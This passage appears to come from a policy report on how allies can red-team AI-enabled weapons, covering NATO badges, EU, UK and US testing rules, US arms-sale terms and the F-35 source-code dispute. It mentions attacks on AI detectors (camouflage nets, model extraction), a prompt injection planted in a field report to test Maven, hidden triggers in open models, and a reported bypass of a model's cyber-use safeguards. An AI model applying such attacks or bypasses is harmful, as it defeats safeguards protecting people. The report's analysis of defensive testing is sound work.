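*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the EU's European Defence Agency, collects standards, test methods and recommendations from defence companies, universities and ministries. Its contributors include people from Airbus, Thales, MBDA and TNO. The paper describes its approach as "food for thought", so no ministry has to follow it. Its section on "model deception" fills less than one of about a hundred pages, and none of its 14 recommendations has adversarial testing in its title. One recommends relying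 more on runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates. That could help when systems are retrained often, but it would catch an attack only if the monitor detected something wrong.

Britain's rules have more force at home. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, which puts the ministry's 2022 principles into practice. One of those principles requires AI to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The ministry must also keep reviewing and testing performance, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. A British team therefore could not simply rely on an old Dutch result after the supplier had retrained the detector. But the ministry hasn't set one attack or pass mark for all systems, and doing so would make little sense for software as different as a drone detector and a payroll tool.

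The United States has the clearest requirement for testing against adversaries, but it covers only weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing to show that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But three months later, DARPA told bidders that the Pentagon lacked proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, which play the adversary in tests.

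| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Political commitment by members | Testing of security and robustness; no set attack |
| European Defence Agency's white paper | Nobody | A short section on deceiving models |
| JSP 936 | Britain's defence ministry | Robust and secure AI, with continuing review |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Performance against adversaries who adapt |

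All four could accept the same red-team report as evidence, but a report that satisfied the British ministry would not necessarily satisfy the Pentagon, since each decides for itself what "robust" or "realistic" means. Sofia and colleagues propose an open robustness benchmark for 2027 to 2029, which would give allies a shared score.

### NATO's badges

In its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), NATO promised a more practical form of approval, called Innovation Badges. A product could earn one through tests at DIANA's centres, at members' own test centres or in exercises. NATO presented the badges as a "seal of approval" that would let members quickly find products that had been tested, vetted for security and made less risky to buy.

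NATO officials later said a badge would rate a system from one to ten on each of several uses, such as defending a convoy or a border, according to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*. Procurement officers in different countries could then compare products on the same terms. Observers from other innovation ranges watch each test so that a score from Latvia means the same as one from Italy. An official compared the badge with the Common Criteria arrangement, which builds trust in a similar way.

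The comparison is a little generous to the badge, because the Common Criteria grade the attacker as well as the product, and the published descriptions of the badge don't mention an equivalent. A score of eight for convoy protection could mean that the system stopped most drones flying towards it in the ordinary way. The buyer wouldn't know how it performed against a pilot who had studied its software unless the range ran that test and reported the result separately.

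The test procedure is partly civilian. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports that NATO worked with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia to adapt a European standard for testing counter-drone systems. This is a sensible way to start quickly, but a standard for protecting an airport from careless hobbyists would need a lot of adaptation before it covered an army trying to get its drones through. The testers already know the difference, because modified battlefield drones defeated most of the jammers in the first round at Latvia's range.

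Frequent updates are the hardest problem for the badge. The badge applies to the configuration that the range tested, and significant changes reduce its validity or require a retest. A system may keep the badge after a minor update, but in May 2026 NATO was still negotiating with its members which updates count as minor. A supplier could call retraining a minor update because it changes neither hardware nor code. A safer rule would treat every retrained model as a new configuration and require a retest.

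Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said companies could ask for a new badge after changing a system, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter drone vendor pool for nations* (2026). NATO wanted a testing campaign about every six weeks. But Palestini estimated that drone tactics in Ukraine had changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025, so tactics could change two or three times between campaigns.

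### Who tested the "NATO-tested" systems?

In July 2026 NATO promised a counter-drone marketplace whose systems would be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible, and available for purchase". It opened on 5 November with 16 systems, but it is unclear how much testing NATO itself had done by then.

NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025) required a company's home government to certify that the company's counter-drone system was already in operational use with NATO countries, NATO bodies or allied forces, and had been field-tested in representative conditions. Prototypes were not eligible. The certificate required the company's contact details and an official's signature, but not a test report. NCIA then judged bids on how well the systems detected, tracked, identified and defeated drones, whether they worked with other equipment, and on price, support and delivery. The notice didn't list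 a NATO test as a condition of entry. It required compliance with NATO's cybersecurity standards but didn't mention attacks on AI.

This is already a loose form of recognition, because NCIA accepts a government's word that somebody has tested the system. Use by soldiers, especially in Ukraine, is some evidence of how well the system works. But the government that signs the certificate may want a company from its country to win export orders, and the certificate doesn't record the software version or what the enemy tried against it.

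In May, Palestini said NATO would choose the systems and sign contracts before running its own standardised tests, ideally in September, to give buyers "reasonable assurance" of the systems' performance. The first badges were due to follow the same month. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) mentions neither badges nor results from those tests. It reports that allied countries and Ukraine had already deployed the systems, and that the money set aside for further tests is for nations or NATO commands to use. Some of the systems may therefore not yet have been "NATO-tested" on the day the marketplace opened.

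The tests now have fairly clear tasks to work from. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, lists four:

- protecting a small site, such as a command post
- protecting an area up to three kilometres across, such as an airbase
- watching and protecting 20 kilometres of border
- protecting a moving convoy up to 300 metres long, at up to 50 kilometres an hour

These are good definitions of the place to defend, but they don't specify the attacker. A convoy test with one drone approaching along the road would fit the fourth task, and so would a test with twenty drones, half of them decoys. To make the scores comparable, NATO would have to specify the number of drones, their behaviour and how much their pilots may learn about the defending system beforehand.

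No country has to accept the result. In the 2025 plan, members agreed only to speed up the "cross-recognition of certification standards" voluntarily, and each remains responsible for carrying out the plan. An official told UK Defence Journal that the badge is "an assurance level by a trusted party", not a certification. Members can buy through the marketplace without a further tender, but a ministry can still run its own tests first. NATO has arranged common funding for such tests, which can be used, for instance, to lease a system for a month or two.

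NATO had good reason not to make the badge binding. A formal certificate would have taken longer to agree, and members would probably have resisted any rule that forced them to accept a foreign range's test results for a weapon their soldiers depend on. The disadvantage is that Norway, Poland and Britain may each run the same test on the same system, and a small company may have to lend out its few prototypes three times.

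The badge could still matter a lot in practice. NATO hopes it will become a de facto requirement for companies that want to sell through the marketplace, according to UK Defence Journal. A large country with its own ranges can treat a high score as a reason to start testing. A small country that needs to protect an airbase next month, and has nowhere to jam a signal or fly a target drone, will probably rely on the score instead of running its own tests.

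## May a buyer attack an American AI-enabled weapon it has bought?

A country that doesn't want to rely on someone else's test results can test a system itself, as far as the seller allows. The public rules for American weapons leave room for attacks from outside, such as painting a lorry's roof to fool a drone, but much less for opening the system up. The standard terms of a US government sale don't mention security testing, but they restrict modifying, copying and lending the equipment. For at least one missile, an extra clause bans the instruments a serious test would need.

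### What the buyer receives

Allies buy American weapons in two main ways. In a Foreign Military Sale, the buyer signs a Letter of Offer and Acceptance with the US government, which supplies the weapon from its own stocks or buys it from the manufacturer. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer signs a contract with the manufacturer, which needs an export licence from the State Department.

Either way, the buyer usually gets the equipment, spare parts, training and manuals. It seldom gets the source code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Detailed drawings and specifications need separate approval. Under DSCA's sales manual, American officials may sell them for maintenance only if the buyer has no other viable way to maintain the equipment, and for study only if the Pentagon would also let the buyer manufacture the item. If a company owns the drawings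 or specifications, it must also agree.

A buyer must also state what it wants the data for. The manual's categories are operation and maintenance, or production, further development and improvement. Security testing is not listed, although "improvement" could perhaps cover repairing a weakness that a red team found.

In a direct commercial sale, the buyer can negotiate testing rights with the company, but the company can't promise more than its licence permits. Without a further agreement approved by the State Department, the company may share only the technical data needed to train people in basic operation and maintenance. Licence conditions vary from sale to sale and are rarely public, so there is no general answer to whether they allow a buyer to attack the product.

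### Bans, conditions and silence

The public terms of a Foreign Military Sale are much clearer. They apply to every such sale, even if nobody attaches them to the sale document, according to DSCU's *Introduction to Security Cooperation*. The table applies DSCA's *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* to a red team that wants to attack an American camera drone.

| Subject | What the buyer accepts | Effect on a red team |
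|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use for self-defence, internal security and a few other aims | Silence: neither testing nor training is on the list |
| Possession | Only the buyer's officers, employees and agents may hold the equipment | A foreign team needs written American consent to take the drone |
| Changes and copies | No modification or replication without American consent | A condition on retraining the detector or building a copy |
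| Secrecy | American-level protection for classified items and data | A limit on publishing results |
| Anti-tamper devices | The US may build them in | A physical obstacle to opening the drone |

If the Dutch army bought the drone, its testers could lay patterned nets over their own lorries, fly the drone over them and count how many lorries it missed. The standard terms don't forbid this. Their list of permitted purposes omits testing, but it also omits training, which any army would need before it could use a drone in self-defence.

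It is less clear whether the testers could try model extraction, which means building a copy of the detector from its outputs. The ban on replicating items without consent might cover such a copy, and it also mentions "derivatives" where it deals with passing equipment on. Retraining the original detector to withstand the nets would more clearly be a modification, so the Dutch could need permission to fix a weakness even if they were free to look for it.

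The terms don't mention reverse engineering, but the buyer promises to respect proprietary rights, and taking the software apart could breach that promise or the ban on modification. The terms also have no clause on publishing a buyer's own results, though classification would probably prevent publication for most weapons. Separate rules govern which allies may read the red team's report.

If the Dutch wanted Norwegian help, they could keep the drone themselves and fly it over nets made by the Norwegians. That seems to avoid a transfer of possession, though the Norwegians might still see restricted information. Several allies could also buy together. DSCA has separate terms for sales in which one NATO country or body takes the lead and the agreement names the other recipients.

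The two governments agree to settle disagreements by consultation and not to take them to an international tribunal or another third party. In practice, a buyer who is unsure whether a test is allowed has to ask Washington, and a cautious official may prefer to skip the test rather than ask.

Anti-tamper measures work without anyone's consent. AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper* lists deterring changes to a system's capability among their aims. They can protect software as well as hardware, and DSCA's sales manual gives "software algorithms" as an example, so an AI detector is a likely candidate. The US can't offer a protected weapon for sale until a Pentagon office has approved the protection plan, and officials must finish checking the protection 60 days before export. The standard terms include a promise that the protection won't affect operations, maintenance or logistics if the buyer follows the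 technical documents, but no such promise about testing.

Ordinary software licences can add further restrictions, especially for the language model on a ground station. Some commercial licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer the product or share benchmark results with anyone else. A ministry that notices these clauses can negotiate them away if its order is large.

### A missile that buyers may not instrument

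DSCA forbids buyers of JASSM, an American cruise missile that Poland, Finland and Australia have bought, to test or use it with test instruments, data links or devices that record the traffic between its electronic parts. Every JASSM sale must include this ban, which covers the missile, the aircraft that launches it and any aircraft that follows it. Each missile must also stay in a sealed container unless an American representative is present. This rule does not apply in war or when the buyer faces an imminent threat to its existence and no representative is immediately available.

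The rule was looser in 2011, when DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 186* allowed such instruments with prior written approval and let buyers record the aircraft's displays and use the missile's own data links. The current clause contains neither exception. The US government could presumably still agree to an exception, but the buyer would have to negotiate it.

This matters because a missile flies only once. If a buyer sets up a decoy and the missile hits it, the buyer can tell from the crater that something went wrong, but not whether the decoy fooled the seeker, the navigation drifted or somebody entered the wrong coordinates. A buyer could still fire the missile at a target and inspect the impact site, but that is an expensive test and the least informative kind of black-box test.

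Not every missile has such a ban. DSCA's clause for SLAM-ER, another American air-launched missile, sets strict rules on fences, locks, inventories and repairs but contains nothing about testing. A buyer therefore has to read the special clauses of each sale, because the standard terms do not include the ban on testing JASSM.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the red team can do | Main limit |
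|---|---|---|
| Black-box field trial | Use nets, smoke, decoys and jamming, and count failures | It sees that an attack worked but not how nearly others did |
| Trial with the seller's engineers | The same, with scores and logs from inside the system | The seller chooses what to show and learns the buyer's attacks |
| Full white-box analysis | Compute attacks directly, search for hidden faults, try repairs | It needs the weights and skilled people, and may still miss a trigger |

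Suppose the drone reports a lorry whenever its confidence exceeds 50 percent. One camouflage net lowers the confidence to 48 percent and another to 5 percent. The operator's screen shows nothing in either case, so a black-box team can't tell that the second net is much better without repeated flights. Testing 30 designs ten times each takes 300 flights, or ten days at 30 flights a day. With the model's weights, the team could compare the designs on a computer overnight and flight-test only the best three, which takes one day.

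The middle level can provide much of this benefit at less risk to the seller. The buyer could send its nets, or pictures of them, to an American laboratory, which would run them through the real detector and return only the scores. The buyer would have to trust the laboratory to use the right version of the software. It would also reveal which attacks it feared, though this matters less for a close ally than for a country that has quarrelled with Washington.

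### The F-35 precedent

Britain's long argument over the F-35 fighter shows what a favoured ally can obtain. Britain joined the programme earlier than any other foreign partner and was more deeply involved. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Peter Ruddock, then head of Lockheed Martin in Britain, said the country paid about $2 billion to join and got a quarter share of the early discussions, alongside three American armed services.

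Britain wanted to make urgent software upgrades to its aircraft without waiting for American permission, and warned that it would not sign up for production otherwise. FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty* reports that President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed in 2006 that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", meaning that it could operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft. Their statement, as reported, left the details for later.

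British MPs didn't think that was enough. They wanted the government to put most of its effort into a "Plan B" aircraft if firm assurances didn't arrive by the end of the year, FlightGlobal reported, although Britain had already spent £560 million. On 12 December the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, signed the next agreement and said he had received the assurances that day.

Three years later the United States announced that no partner would get the source code. "That includes everybody," an American programme official told Reuters, as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). An American facility would develop the software and distribute upgrades to all users. In *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues (2010) treated the announcement as reopening a dispute that the two leaders had settled. Their complaint is fair,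 although the published part of the 2006 statement promised an ability to upgrade and never mentioned source code. Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage.

The partners did get narrower control. Australia, Canada and Britain set up a joint reprogramming laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to prepare mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise the radars and other signals it meets. The staff can adapt what the aircraft recognises without rewriting the recognition software.

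American sales of other electronic warfare equipment involve a similar choice. Some buyers receive the underlying signal data and reprogram the equipment at home, while an American facility reprograms it for others. Washington approves the data separately for each country and type of aircraft. The same arrangement could work for an AI detector. Trusted buyers would retrain it at home on pictures of their own terrain, and other buyers would send their pictures to the United States. Only the trusted buyers could easily red-team the new version before flying it.

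Israel got further than Britain by adding its own equipment. Like Britain, it had threatened not to buy the F-35 without the source code and did not get it, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009). But the United States let Israel install its own command and electronic warfare systems, and in 2020 delivered an F-35 built as an instrumented test aircraft for Israel's flight test centre. Israel can freely examine its own additions and measure how the whole aircraft behaves with them, but it still has to treat much of the American software as a black box.

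The clearest public statement about a buyer's right to attack a weapon it has bought came from Lockheed Martin in 2017. The Times had reported that the F-35's software was vulnerable to cyberattack and that Britain wouldn't be able to test its security independently. Gavin Robinson, an MP, asked the company whether Britain could freely "stress-test" ALIS, the ground system that handles the aircraft's maintenance and mission planning. Jeff Babione, who ran the programme for Lockheed Martin, said he was "not aware of any constraints" and thought Britain could run whatever tests it found appropriate. If Britain wanted changes after testing, it would normally take them to the joint programme office.

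That answer is encouraging but doesn't settle much, because Babione was describing what he knew rather than quoting a contract, and he was talking about a logistics system, not the software that identifies targets. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Unclear for take-off?* (2017) welcomed the assurances about cyber-testing and accepted them "for the time being". It also asked for updates every six months and for information on how well Lockheed Martin protected the data that ALIS collected about British aircraft.

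### Recent purchases of military AI

In March 2025 NCIA bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations. Maven, which officers had tried at Nellis, combines data from many sources and uses AI, including language models. NATO stressed that it completed the purchase only six months after setting the requirement. It hasn't published the contract, and it didn't mention a right to red-team the system in its announcement.

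NCIA may well have such a right, because it protects NATO's networks and would have reason to ask for one. But a right to test Palantir's platform might not cover the weights of a language model that another company supplied for it. A NATO red team could plant a false instruction in a field report and see whether the system followed it, but might need the model supplier's help to find out why it did. Norway or Poland, whose officers will read Maven's output, would presumably have to ask NCIA for the test results.

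The Netherlands agreed in October 2025 to join the US Air Force's programme for autonomous combat aircraft, which will fly alongside crewed fighters. It isn't publicly clear what access the Dutch will have to the software. They have one advantage over Britain in 2006, because the US Air Force wants to be able to swap autonomy programs from different suppliers on the same aircraft. A buyer might therefore one day install its own program and test it with full access. The Americans would still have to approve the program's connection to the flight controls.

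A different problem arises when the country that buys a weapon doesn't operate it. In March 2025, Britain announced an order of Altius attack drones for Ukraine from the American company Anduril. Ukrainian units would fly them, so they, rather than Britain, would discover how the enemy defeats the drones. The announcement didn't cover testing rights. Britain could have asked for a clause letting Ukrainian units report failures directly to British testers, but whether it did isn't publicly known.

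Governments keep most arms contracts secret, so none of these cases shows that a buyer lacks testing rights. The F-35 is better documented largely because its partners argued in public.

### The duty to review new weapons

Many buyers have a legal reason to ask for more. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to review any new weapon they develop or acquire to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are parties, as are nearly all NATO members. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its own weapons as a matter of policy.

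One rule the reviewers must apply forbids weapons that soldiers can't direct at a specific military target. Whether a drone that picks out vehicles by itself meets this rule depends partly on how often it mistakes a bus for a military lorry. An overall accuracy figure can hide such mistakes if the test included few buses, so the reviewers would need the results for each type of vehicle. They would probably also need the test pictures, to check whether the buses looked anything like those in their own country.

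It is less clear whether a legal review needs red-team results. Reviewers generally judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, and the buyer isn't at fault for an enemy's trickery. But an army that buys a drone for use against Russia should expect Russian decoys. If a cheap marking can make the drone attack ambulances, that is relevant to how the army may lawfully use it. A sensible review would cover at least the attacks the enemy is known to use.

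The Protocol places the duty on the buyer but gives it no right to the seller's evidence. Under DSCA's standard terms, the buyer notes its obligations under humanitarian law, but the terms include no promise of data for meeting them. A reviewer who can't get enough evidence can advise against the purchase or attach conditions, for example that the drone may select targets only where there are no civilian vehicles, or that an operator must confirm each target. These conditions may remove some of the speed that made the drone attractive.

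It is also disputed whether a system like Maven counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", since people decide what to do with its output. A cautious state could review it anyway.

### Why sellers hold back

The United States has good reasons for many of these limits. Its own forces fly the same aircraft and fire the same missiles, so a leak from one buyer could endanger American crews. StrategyPage attributed the 2009 decision to the risk of a hostile or competing nation getting the code. AI makes the problem worse, because anyone who copies the weights has most of what the company is selling, and because many weaknesses in a known model cannot be fully fixed.

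Ruddock argued for keeping the fleet the same. If one partner changes its software, it loses some of the benefits of common upgrades and may cause problems that nobody else can help to solve. Instruments on a missile also record how well it performs, and an enemy would want that data for its air defences.

Moore and colleagues accept that the United States is fully justified in protecting its best technology, but they worry that restrictions discourage allies from joining American programmes, since other countries will ask what they can expect if Britain is treated this way. There is a strong case for keeping weights and source code secret, but a weak one for refusing to tell a buyer how confident the detector was about the buyer's own lorry under its own camouflage net.

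### How buyers can cope

A buyer has the most leverage before it signs. In a Foreign Military Sale, the Pentagon normally uses the same contract clauses and inspection procedures as for its own purchases, but the buyer can request others. The buyer could ask the manufacturer to run named attacks and report the results by type of vehicle, or ask for permission in advance to fit a recorder and let two named allies attend the trial. The buyer would have to pay for the extra work, and the Pentagon can refuse the request.

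A buyer who discovers a weakness after signing may have to pay for the repair. The US government gives no general warranty on what it sells. It will repair or replace items sold from its own stocks if their design is so defective that they can't do their job, but this probably doesn't cover a drone that fails only under a special net, because the drone otherwise works. Buyers can request a contractual warranty at extra cost, and one that covers named attacks might be worth more to them than a right to test.

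Some countries avoid the limits by buying or building AI at home, which gives them full access but often a less capable product. For a small buyer, the cheapest way to improve testing may be to share black-box test results with other countries that fly the same drone, since three armies can fly 100 flights each much more easily than one can fly 300.

### When Washington can withdraw the model

A buyer can lose access to a commercial model it has tested if the model runs on the supplier's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new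 frontier models* (2026) reported that the order came days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order used export law in an unprecedented way by restricting the mere use of a model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). The department later allowed release to certain trusted partners, then withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

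By Anthropic's account, the government issued the order because it was worried about a possible way round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for cyberattack work, such as finding flaws in software. The company considered the problem narrow and said that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's view, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. An allied red team that found such a way round might now worry that reporting it to Washington would lead to its own headquarters losing the model.

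The government's aim was reasonable, since a model that helps an attacker find software flaws can do harm within days. But defenders lost access to it too. In an open letter reported by iTnews, security experts protested that adversaries had models nearly as capable.

No ally is publicly known to have lost a military system in those 18 days. An army could still prepare by keeping a second model ready and red-teaming both, because an attack that fails against one may succeed against the other. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a product that switches between publicly available models and advertises it as free of export-control risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Switching helps if a model becomes unavailable, but it makes testing harder because a red team can't be sure which model will be used.

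An army can avoid the problem by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. Nobody can then withdraw the model, and the red team has the weights. In June, however, Axios singled out GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the most talked-about open model. A defence ministry would have to search that model for hidden triggers, and might not find them even with full access to the weights.
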